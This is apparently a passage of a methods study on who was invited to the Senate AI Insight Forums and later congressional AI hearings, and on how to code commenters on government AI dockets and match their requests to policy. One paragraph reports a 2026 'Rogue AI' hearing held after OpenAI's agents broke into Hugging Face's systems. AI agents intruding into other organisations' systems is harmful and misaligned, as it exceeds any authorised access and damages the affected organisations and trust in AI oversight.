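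## Who was invited to the Senate AI forums and to hearings since 2025

Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" outside the committee system, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In their 2024 report, they also justified the forums by saying that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee".

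Senators from both parties hosted the forums, so the guest lists show whom they invited when no single committee chair controlled the panel. Since January 2025, Republicans have chaired the committees in both chambers, and the share of company executives on their AI panels has ranged from all to none.

### Two lists of the same guests

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), compiled for Tech Policy Press while the forums were going on, records the attendees. The working group later published an official list, with links to written statements from most participants in the last eight forums.

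Miller counts 22 guests at the first forum, while the official list has 31 names. Nine organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, have two people each on the official list. Counting each organisation once gives 22, so the other nine people were probably colleagues accompanying the invited guests. Across all nine forums, Miller counts 165 guests and the official list has 174.

The official list can also mislead a coder because it came out months after the forums, when some participants had changed jobs. It lists Alex Stamos as formerly of Stanford, Jessica Brandt as formerly of the Brookings Institution and Yael Eisenstat as formerly of the Anti-Defamation League, but Miller lists all three in those posts at the time. A coder using only the official list would put three of the 18 people at the elections forum under "no current organisation".

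### Coding the nine forums

The table below codes each person at all nine forums by their main post. The posts come from Miller's list, except for the first forum, where they come from the official list with each organisation counted once. As in the codebook described earlier, a current post at an AI company takes precedence over a university post.

"Business" combines companies, investors, consultancies and trade associations. "Research" combines universities, research institutes and think tanks, because several participants came from university policy centres. "Civil society" covers advocacy groups, charities and professional bodies, but not unions. State officials and people with no current organisation go under "other".

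| Forum | People | Business | Unions | Research | Civil society | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural | 22 | 55% | 14% | 9% | 18% | 5% |
| Innovation | 21 | 38% | 5% | 33% | 19% | 5% |
| Workforce | 15 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| High-impact uses | 16 | 56% | 6% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Elections | 18 | 28% | 0% | 33% | 28% | 11% |
| Privacy and liability | 16 | 25% | 6% | 19% | 50% | 0% |
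| Transparency and copyright | 19 | 53% | 16% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| AI risks | 17 | 41% | 6% | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| National security | 21 | 52% | 5% | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| All nine | 165 | 42% | 10% | 27% | 16% | 5% |

Miller's tallies provide a rough check. She counted 44 people from industry among the 108 at the first six forums, and this rule gives 42. The two counts agree exactly on the workforce forum, with four people from industry, five from unions, three academics and three from think tanks. She counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people at the first seven forums, or 10 per cent, while the lists contain 14, or 11 per cent. She may not have counted the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, as a union.

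Business was the largest group overall, at 42 per cent, but not a majority. Its share depends somewhat on how the coder treats borderline organisations. Leaving out four consultancies and a law firm lowers it to 39 per cent, while adding three nonprofits that build or promote AI (SeedAI, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI) instead raises it to 44 per cent. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the average business share of witnesses at congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, which was 17 per cent.

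Business had a majority at four forums, but the business guests at the copyright forum were on opposite sides. Publishers, broadcasters, film studios and Sony Music attended alongside the technology firms, and publishers in particular objected to AI companies training models on their work. Excluding Sony and the three media trade associations, businesses held six of the 19 seats, or 32 per cent.

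The leading model developers had far fewer seats than business as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta held nine of the 165 seats, or 5 per cent, and adding Microsoft brings the share to 8 per cent. Several of the nine were at forums on elections or everyday uses of AI. The forum on AI risks, the closest in subject to frontier AI, included one person each from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside eight researchers.

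No serving federal official took part in any of the nine forums, although federal bureaucrats have historically made up a quarter of congressional witnesses. Officials may have spoken to senators at the three briefings, one of them classified, that preceded the forums.

### Organisations came back more often than people

Miller writes that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of only two speakers to attend more than one forum. The official list contradicts this, with five people who each attended two:

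- Schmidt, who chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank
- Ylli Bajraktari, the think tank's chief executive
- Alex Karp of the data company Palantir
- Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association
- Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute.

Bajraktari may have come to the first forum only as Schmidt's colleague. Without him, four people attended twice, which is still double Miller's figure.

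Many more organisations than people were at several forums. The table lists the 17 that sent someone to at least two, leaving out universities.

| Forums attended | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Four | Microsoft |
| Three | Google, AFL-CIO, Special Competitive Studies Project, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation |
| Two | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Hugging Face, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Aerospace Industries Association, Motion Picture Association, Brookings, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Center for Democracy and Technology, Brennan Center for Justice |

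Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, sent its co-founder Marc Andreessen to the innovation forum and another partner, Martin Casado, to the one on AI risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sent different researchers to the last two forums, which were held on the same day. A count of people who attended more than one forum would miss both organisations.

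Together the 17 organisations held 40 of the 165 seats, or 24 per cent. Ten of them are companies or trade associations, so business made up a somewhat larger share of repeat guests than of all guests. But large organisations have more experts to send, and the list also includes the AFL-CIO and two groups that often criticise technology companies or the government. The effective number of organisations, calculated as for committees, is about 118, so invitations to the forums were spread very widely. Repeat attendance alone is poor evidence of a closed group.

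### Claims of balance and what the lists can't show

The working group wrote that it aimed to include three broad groups at each forum: companies that develop, deploy and use AI; their suppliers; and academics and civil society, including unions and civil rights leaders. It met this aim on a loose reading, since every forum had guests from business and research, and eight of the nine included a union. Unions and civil society groups together held 26 per cent of the seats.

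Critics mostly objected to the first forum. Ryan-Mosely, writing for MIT Technology Review, noted that its guest list heavily favoured technology executives. According to Miller, around 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from high-profile technology companies. Current company staff held only ten of the 22 seats (45 per cent), or 12 (55 per cent) if Schmidt and Bill Gates, who used to run Google and Microsoft, are included. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, said she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad that later ones were more diverse.

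The first forum's panel had one of the highest business shares, and later forums could not fully make up for this because far fewer senators attended them. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where they could not ask questions. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the forum on AI risks, and only five went to the one on national security.

Miller calls the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil society (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center) and one from a union (the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers), together 14 per cent of the panel. The share at the forum on AI risks was 12 per cent, but that panel included academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had publicly called for a pause in AI development. At the national security forum, the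 guests from outside business included a retired general, a retired colonel and a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Miller's judgement therefore seems fair, though it depends more on the guests' backgrounds than on the business share, which was higher at three other forums.

Forum guests did not all get equal time or attention. The fourth forum allowed two hours for 16 people, or seven and a half minutes each if split equally. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of that time. Schumer spoke repeatedly about China when he opened the national security forum, then put his first few questions to Schmidt.

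The official account could also omit a guest's objections. The working group's summary of the national security forum reports that participants agreed on the need for robust investment. According to Miller, many of the industry guests asked the government to make "big bets on AI", but Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected and wanted strict oversight of how the government would spend the money. A coder who used only the guest list and the summary would record that a union attended but miss what it argued.

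The forum on AI risks provides some evidence that people's affiliations help predict their opinions. Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to estimate the probability that AI would lead to doom. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. But Russell had a strong view of his own, the forum was closed, and nobody has published a table of the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly warned of serious risks, so an employer's financial interest does not always lead its staff to play them down.

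The forums had little effect on legislation. The working group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development, and said every participant at the innovation forum supported that amount. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Congress has done little to follow up on the recommendations.

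### Five hearings with very different panels

The table below lists witnesses at five hearings from 2025 and 2026, all chaired by Republicans. The last column counts only the people who testified, with trade associations classed as business.

| Hearing | Chair | Witnesses | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the AI Race, Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | Ted Cruz | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | 4 of 4 |
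| AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership, House Energy and Commerce, 21 May 2025 | Gus Bilirakis | Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst) | 2 of 4 |
| Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots, Senate Judiciary, 16 September 2025 | Josh Hawley | Jane Doe, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine (parents), Robbie Torney (Common Sense Media), Mitch Prinstein (American Psychological Association) | 0 of 5 |
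| Less Hype, More Help, Senate Commerce, 3 March 2026 | Ted Budd | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Damion Shelton (Agility Robotics), Brittany Ng (Siemens), Mark Muro (Brookings) | 3 of 4 |
| Rogue AI, Senate Homeland Security, 30 September 2026 | Josh Hawley | Included Paul Ohm (Georgetown University) and Chris Painter (METR) | Not calculated |

Nine of the 17 witnesses at the first four hearings, or 53 per cent, came from business. The share was close to that on the House panel but ranged from zero to 100 per cent in the Senate.

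Cruz's hearing had the narrowest panel, with nobody to speak for workers, consumers or critics of the companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gives the hearing's purpose as examining how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation. It divides the AI supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software, and presents the witnesses as representing these three parts, so someone studying supply chains may well consider the panel varied.

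All four executives urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, but they disagreed about the need for federal work on standards. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to do that work, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman thought it unnecessary but possibly helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

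The House hearing two weeks later dealt with the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the full committee had approved the week before. The panel looks evenly divided by affiliation, with two business witnesses, a think tank fellow and the head of a research institute critical of the industry, but three of the four witnesses favored restricting state regulation. Heather and Thierer supported a moratorium and Bhargava preferred national rules to a patchwork of state policies, while Kak opposed the ban, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Coding witnesses only by employer would understate the advantage of those who wanted to restrict state regulation.

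No state official testified, although the hearing was about whether states could enforce their own laws. The official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), includes six submissions from state officials or their national associations. They came from New Jersey's attorney general, California's privacy agency, Virginia legislators, and national associations of attorneys general, state legislatures and state governments. Unions, consumer groups and others that a committee does not invite can also send letters, but members cannot question a letter. A dataset should list these submissions in a separate table and not count the senders as witnesses.

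Budd's hearing in March 2026 covered AI's benefits in health care, manufacturing and robotics. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes a panel of three witnesses from industry and one, Muro, from a think tank. Muro resisted the purely optimistic account, but mainly by pointing out that the country had missed its target for AI research funding and by asking for federal support for regional AI clusters. The panel therefore had no strong critic, even with a witness from outside industry. None of the three companies is known for building frontier models, so under the earlier inclusion rule the hearing would probably reach only Level 2.

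### Invitations that companies declined

The two hearings Hawley chaired had different panels from the others partly because some invitees refused to come. At the chatbot hearing, he said he had invited the companies and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to attend or send someone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) records his complaint that the companies did not want to be part of the conversation.

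A year later Hawley held the "Rogue AI" hearing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Ohm, a law professor, discussed what existing law could do about the breach. Painter, whose nonprofit works with AI developers to study their models, asked for more public disclosure of capabilities and incidents, according to Krishnan.

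The executives' absence does not show that companies had lost access to Congress. Someone who can turn down a senator's invitation without an obvious penalty may have more power than someone who needs one. Altman and Zuckerberg had accepted invitations to Schumer's first forum, and Altman had also accepted one to Cruz's hearing, where he faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers", according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI was still willing to appear elsewhere after Altman's refusal in September 2026, and sent a senior representative to the New York City Council five days later.

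A witness dataset needs separate columns for the people a committee invited and the people who appeared. If Meta had accepted its invitation, the chatbot panel would have had at least one company witness among six, or 17 per cent. Refusals usually become public only when a chair complains, so the invitation column will have gaps, probably more for friendly hearings than for hostile ones.

The chatbot panel also shows a flaw in coding witnesses strictly by employer. Doe told the subcommittee that she was a small business owner and Garcia said she was a lawyer, but both testified as mothers about what chatbots had done to their sons. Strict coding could count Doe as a business witness. Both women belong under "no current organisation", with their lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google recorded in the "interests" column.

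### Subject, chair and party

Republicans chaired all five hearings, so control by one party cannot explain the differences between the panels. The hearings' subjects explain them better. People who make AI products testified at the hearings on winning the AI race or spreading useful products, and families harmed by a chatbot testified at the chatbot hearing. The forums, which had bipartisan hosts, show the same pattern. Half of the 16 union seats were at two of the nine forums, one on the workforce and the other on transparency and copyright.

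A hearing's subject is hard to separate from its chair, who picks both the subject and the witnesses. Krishnan notes that Hawley's support for strict liability puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley held critical hearings in two different committees, so a venue count would record two active committees even though one senator was responsible for both. If he lost his chairmanships, the number of critical hearings might fall even if nobody else in Congress changed position.

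Party still matters for individual invitations. Akin Gump identifies Thierer again, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center as the three Republican witnesses at a September 2025 House Judiciary hearing on overriding state AI laws. All three argued for federal law to override state rules, while Democratic witnesses wanted to keep state safeguards. None of the three came from a company, so the majority could make a case that many AI companies favour without calling a company witness. Together with the May hearing, this suggests that a party's position can predict its witnesses' testimony better than their affiliations do.

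The minority does not always use its influence to bring in critics. At Cruz's hearing, Cantwell argued for promoting American AI abroad and said "let's allow these people to do what they do best", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. She differed from Cruz on some points, including the value of federal standards. But when leaders of both parties see AI as a race that American companies should win, neither has much reason to invite someone who questions the race. A favourable image protected the nuclear monopoly in a similar way, although in AI some critics still reached the Senate through Hawley's hearings.

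A fairer test of party control would compare the same committee, on the same subject, before and after its majority changed. Altman's testimony is the closest available case. He told a Democratic-led Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 that licensing might be needed, and in 2025 he warned the Republican-led Commerce Committee against rules that could slow American companies. The different majority, the different committee and two years of competition could each explain the change.

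### Familiar organisations and the missing wider count

Several organisations from the 2023 forums returned in these hearings. OpenAI and Microsoft appeared before Cruz, and General Catalyst, whose adviser Teresa Carlson had attended the national security forum, sent Bhargava to the House. Critics of the industry also returned, with Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association attending the privacy forum and later testifying on chatbots. Brookings was at two forums. Its fellow Nicol Turner Lee spoke at two House hearings in September 2025, and Muro appeared for it in 2026. Committees seem to rely on familiar organisations whether they want support for the industry or criticism of it, which would suggest a regular policy subsystem more than a monopoly.

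These hearings are selected cases. The three from 2025 were chosen because their panels differed so much, so averaging them cannot show how often business dominates AI hearings. They had 13 witnesses in total, about 13 per cent of Stanford HAI's count for that year. That count sorts witnesses by subject and chamber. No published count of AI witnesses by affiliation appears to cover the whole of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) or the 119th (2025–2026).

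POPVOX's *Senate Witness Explorer* could help with a full count for the Senate, since it extracts witnesses and their organisations from official hearing records, but its results need checking by hand. Its page for the chatbot hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, lists no witnesses, although the official record names all five in its table of contents. Relying on that page would leave out the only panel in the table with no business witnesses, and the business share would rise from 53 per cent across the four full panels to 75 per cent across the other three.

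## Analysing who writes to government dockets on AI

A docket is the set of written comments that a government body receives on a proposal or a request for information. Anyone can write to a docket, whereas committees choose the witnesses who testify at their hearings. In February 2025 the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. It later published 10,068 responses, about a hundred times the number of witnesses at that year's congressional AI hearings.

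Committees choose who testifies at a hearing, but commenters decide for themselves whether to write to a docket. If companies fill most of the seats at a hearing, the committee wanted to hear from them, whereas if they write most of the comments on a docket, other people may not have heard about it or had time to respond. A docket full of critics isn't good evidence that an issue is open, because officials can read every letter and change nothing. Comment counts show who tried to influence a policy, but finding out who succeeded requires comparing the comments with the policy itself.

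Governments still affect who writes. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in three countries. In early 2024, Colombia's science ministry took comments for nine days on a draft it had released only two days earlier. It did not attach the draft to its announcement, and 73 people replied. Australia's industry department allowed two months in 2023 and received 510 submissions. It also held 11 roundtables for 204 people but did not release their names, so its docket records only part of the consultation.

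In the American case, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, opened a docket in February 2024 on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The docket drew 326 comments in about five weeks. Aaronson (2025) reports in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that the agency asked some 52 questions and most commenters answered only one or two.

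Under the earlier inclusion rule, the NTIA docket reaches Level 3 because its notice was about the most capable general-purpose models. The Action Plan docket probably reaches only Level 2, since its notice also covered data centres, chips and government procurement.

### Duplicates, campaigns and short comments

An analyst should start by recording how many comments the government received, withheld, removed and published. These numbers can change. The law firm Mintz (2025) put the Action Plan total at 8,755 shortly after the deadline. NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, has 10,068, even though the federal office that runs it had removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions. Because of those removals, the published file can't show how large any letter-writing campaign was.

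Dockets can also overlap. NITRD later published 333 responses about updating the national plan for AI research and development, but the government also considered the earlier Action Plan comments for that update. An organisation missing from the 333 may still have contributed through those earlier comments.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI. They looked for duplicates within each docket in two passes. The first matched texts that were identical after removing formatting and capitalisation. The second compared every pair of comments by "Indel similarity", which is based on how many characters must be deleted and inserted to turn one text into the other.

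Tran and colleagues flagged pairs of letters that were more than 90 per cent similar and checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand. Suppose two letters have 1,000 characters each and differ only in one phrase of 80 characters. Turning one into the other takes 80 deletions and 80 insertions. These 160 changes are 8 per cent of the combined 2,000 characters, so the similarity is 92 per cent. In one of the 47 pairs, an artist and the owner of a small animation business sent almost the same letter, which accused OpenAI and Google of seeking exceptions to copyright law.

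This method will miss a campaign if each supporter rewrites the letter, perhaps with a chatbot. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on feedback to proposed rules, found that 60 per cent of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16 per cent of people's claims. Almost none of the models' claims were based on personal experience. An unusual rise in procedural comments could suggest AI-written letters, but lawyers write such comments too.

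A shared subject is even weaker evidence of a campaign. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that about 95 per cent of individual submissions on the Action Plan related to AI and copyright. Many artists could have had the same worry without anyone organising them. The dataset should have separate codes for identical letters, edited templates and letters that only share a subject.

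Whether to delete duplicate letters from a docket depends on the research question. If 600 of 1,000 people send the same letter and everyone else writes their own, the docket has 401 different texts and 1,000 participants. Researchers need the number of texts to study arguments and the number of people to study participation. They can preserve both by keeping one copy of the letter and recording how many people sent it.

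Filters for short comments can change the results even more. Tran and colleagues studied which sources commenters cite, so they dropped comments under two pages. This removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained, and businesses were the largest group (709, or 27 per cent). The filter makes sense for a study of citations, but the 27 per cent is a poor measure of businesses' share of participation.

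### How one codebook makes civil society so large

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 Action Plan comments. After manual corrections, they counted 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. On these figures, comments from civil society outnumbered those from the technology industry by about 35 to one.

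Much of that ratio comes from how the codebook defines its categories. Big Tech is a list of 16 named companies, and Small Tech covers all other technology companies plus venture capital firms. Civil Society covers everyone else, including individuals, universities, governments, large companies outside technology and "all trade associations or councils, regardless of the industry they represent". The table compares these categories with those in the two other studies.

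| Commenter | Carvão and colleagues | Aaronson and Moreno | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Big Tech | Firm | Business |
| AI start-up | Small Tech | Firm | Business |
| JPMorgan Chase | Civil Society | Firm | Business |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Civil Society | Trade association | Trade or coalition group |
| University | Civil Society | Research organisation | University |
| Artist writing alone | Civil Society | Individual | Individual |

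The Big Tech count could hardly have exceeded 16, because the list of Big Tech companies has only 16 names. The list includes Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin but omits Nvidia and Apple, whose comments would count as Small Tech, so the count is a poor measure of how active frontier developers were.

IFP's separate count shows that most of the 9,318 Civil Society comments came from individuals. IFP counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, which leaves 755 from organisations. (The two large numbers are close by coincidence, since Civil Society includes organisations and leaves out the discarded comments.) If all 265 technology comments came from organisations, no more than 490 of the Civil Society comments did, and around 95 per cent of that category would be people writing for themselves. On the same assumption, technology companies made about 35 per cent of the comments from organisations,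 compared with 3 per cent of all the comments that the researchers kept.

Even the 35 per cent figure leaves out much of business. Carvão and colleagues chose 45 submissions to read closely, 25 of them from technology companies and the venture capital sector. The codebook's rule puts the other 20 under Civil Society. Six of those 20 came from industry associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, and three from JPMorgan Chase, Johnson & Johnson and PepsiCo. Counting these nine as business raises its share of the 45 from 56 to 76 per cent. The sample wasn't random, so these percentages don't describe the whole docket, but the rule clearly affects how large business's share appears.

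It also groups opponents together. Business associations wanted one federal standard to override state AI laws, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Carvão and colleagues discuss the associations separately in their text, so the problem mainly affects their totals and charts.

### What 99 per cent agreement means

To check the classification, the researchers gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. The two models agreed on institution type about 99 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the instructions were clear, but not that trade associations belong in Civil Society, because the instructions told both models to put them there. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper on measuring texts with language models, takes its title from this distinction.

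The 99 per cent agreement between the two models is also inflated by the uneven split between categories. About 97 per cent of the comments the researchers kept are in Civil Society, so a model that gave every comment that label would nearly always be right. If both models had assigned labels at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed 94.6 per cent of the time. Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa gives about 0.81, which is still reliable by the usual convention. The researchers report only a rounded agreement figure, so kappa could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.91.

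People corrected a few labels afterwards. They changed the label of a Microsoft engineer, who wrote in a personal capacity, from Big Tech to Civil Society, which seems right. They made the same change for a nonprofit whose members are technology companies, which follows the codebook, but the new label reflects the interests behind the comment less closely.

Agreement was lower, about 85 per cent, when the models labelled each comment's outlook on AI. Some definitions overlap. For example, the instructions list "compete with China" as a typical "Accelerationist" phrase, but a later rule assigns comments about a global AI race to "National Security Hawk".

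The discarded comments need checking too. The researchers removed comments they judged to offer nothing constructive, but one of their examples plainly opposes AI, calling it "a huckster scam" with no place in America's future. Removing 485 comments hardly changes the size of the groups, though it could make the docket look friendlier to AI than it was.

A better test compares the model's answers with answers that people have checked. Tran and colleagues did this when they used a language model to assign organisations to industries, and the model was right for 84 of 100. That is lower than 99 per cent, but it measures accuracy, and the task was harder because the model had to choose among 1,012 industry codes.

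The categories need thought before any test. *When Models Disagree* (2026), on using language models to analyse public comments, has the models choose from business, nonprofit, individual, government or unknown. Many trade associations are legally nonprofits, so two careful coders could disagree about how to classify the US Chamber of Commerce. The witness codebook avoids this problem by giving trade associations a separate code.

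### Choosing the denominator

Aaronson and Moreno sorted commenters by how they described themselves. Their counts for the United States and Australia show how much the business share depends on the choice of denominator.

| Commenters | United States (NTIA) | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 161 |
| Firms | 30 | 106 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 |
| Universities and think tanks | 25 | 66 |
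| Nonprofits | 17 | 65 |
| Government | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 326 | 447 |
| Business share of all comments | 39 of 326 (12%) | 136 of 447 (30%) |
| Business share of organisations | 39 of 85 (46%) | 136 of 286 (48%) |

Among organisations, the share of comments from business (firms and trade associations) is nearly the same in Australia and the United States. By share of all comments, business seems two and a half times as prominent in Australia, almost entirely because individuals wrote 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of the Australian ones.

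Both percentages are correct. The share of all comments is the right measure of how much participation came from business. The share among organisations is better for comparing organised interests, and it's harder for a letter-writing campaign to distort. If, for example, 1,000 more individuals wrote to the NTIA, business's share of all comments would fall from 12 to 3 per cent, while its share among organisations would stay at 46 per cent. A study should publish both percentages, with the raw counts.

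Neither share includes comments that a government keeps private. Australia published 447 of its 510 submissions. The business share among organisations would be 57 per cent if all 63 confidential submissions came from businesses, and 39 per cent if they all came from other kinds of organisation. Companies have an obvious reason to ask for confidentiality, but so do people describing personal harm.

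Aaronson and Moreno write that trade associations submitted 14.3 per cent of the Australian comments, but their table lists 30 out of 447, or 6.7 per cent. The table is more credible because its counts add up to the total. Using the figure in the text would wrongly make business a majority, at 59 per cent, of the organisations that commented.

Colombia doesn't fit the comparison. Academics made up 42 of its 73 respondents and the private sector 18, or 25 per cent. But its form covered respondents' work and expertise more than the organisation they spoke for, and the researchers could not reliably match comments to organisations. The private sector category also includes unions.

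Anonymity limits all these counts. About a third of the individuals who wrote to the NTIA gave no name, and IFP puts the figure at around 40 per cent for the Action Plan. A coder can't tell whether an anonymous commenter works for an AI company. Carvão and colleagues call the Action Plan comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but that description is unjustified because the commenters were self-selected and most wrote about copyright.

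### Matching requests to a policy

To find out whose comments a policy follows, the analyst splits each submission into separate requests. Two coders can look for a request in the final text if it names an action and a responsible body, as in "The Commerce Department should require developers to test models for cyberattack skills". "Support innovation" is too vague to check. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations, between six and seven each on average.

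Every request should come with an exact quotation so that a reader can check it. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built software that does this and applied it to 4,322 submissions about the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act. The software produced 15,368 topic labels supported by 20,951 quotations.

Coders then mark each request as adopted, partly adopted, absent or rejected. They also need to record what the government had already decided.

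| Group | Comments | Different requests | Adopted | Promised before the docket opened | Adopted, leaving out earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 900 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Firms | 60 | 120 | 30 (25%) | 20 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Nonprofits | 40 | 80 | 12 (15%) | 4 | 8 of 76 (11%) |

Individuals wrote 90 per cent of the comments and had the least success. Firms seem to have done much better than nonprofits, but most of the firms' successes were things the government had already promised. Without those, the two groups did about equally well. Excluding them isolates the effect of the docket but can hide earlier influence, since the firms might have persuaded the government to make the promises.

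A published draft is the best baseline for judging whether comments changed a policy. Colombia's ministry said that comments had improved its AI roadmap, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version, which appeared six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content and didn't point out any changes. Australia published an account of what it had heard and linked public concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group. The NTIA's final report gave no details of the public response.

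Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, where at least one measure answered an explicit request. For the United States, they show mainly that the agency didn't document its use of the comments, which is weaker than showing that it ignored them.

### Whose requests the AI Action Plan adopted

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments from organisations. The table combines that comparison with requests that Carvão and colleagues quote.

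| Request | Who made it | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms, business associations | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when funding AI projects |
| Expand data centres and energy supply | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and many others | Yes, and further than commenters suggested |
| Invest in AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google | Yes |
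| Address AI's use of copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals, many organisations | Absent |
| Pass a federal privacy law | Many organisations | Absent |
| Set guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Absent, apart from work on standards |
| Act against "woke AI" | A few organisations | A top priority |

Companies did well on infrastructure and got part of what they wanted on state laws. Universities shared in the success on education. Individuals got nothing on copyright, the subject that dominated their comments. This is roughly what a policy monopoly would produce, since the losing groups can take part and still keep losing. But business didn't get everything either. For instance, many companies and associations wanted a national privacy law, or at least one national standard in place of state rules.

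In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method, topic modelling, in which software finds sets of words that tend to appear together. They compared the topics that different groups raised with those in the plan. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development.

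Karakanta and colleagues' groups include academia, individuals and the private sector. Separating individuals from institutions reveals a contrast that Carvão and colleagues' Civil Society category would hide. Both studies find a gap between industry and the people worried about AI's effects, but only Karakanta and colleagues could compare the comments with the final plan.

A shared topic is weaker evidence than a shared request. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on certain weights. A topic model could treat both as comments on export controls, and a plan that discussed the subject would seem to reflect them equally. Comments on copyright also conflicted, with some organisations wanting stronger enforcement and others wanting broad rights to train models on existing work. The plan avoided copyright, but President Trump supported broad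 training rights in his speech announcing the plan, so a coder who looked only at the plan would miss his position.

IAPP's categories are also questionable. It lists the pressure on state AI laws among the plan's new ideas, although overriding those laws was one of the companies' most common requests. Using federal funding to do this may have been new. Privacy legislation is also a poor test of influence, because the plan contained no legislative priorities.

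The hardest problem is that the administration announced its direction before anyone commented, so commenters could write to match it. The January 2025 order behind the plan aimed at American dominance in AI, and the request for comments said the plan would protect companies from "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Tech Brew (2025) noted at the time that the administration had already committed to some priorities. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that common themes in the industry's submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position, and OpenAI's submission used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. The plan may therefore match the companies' comments because companies influenced the government, because they told it what it wanted to hear, or because both already agreed.

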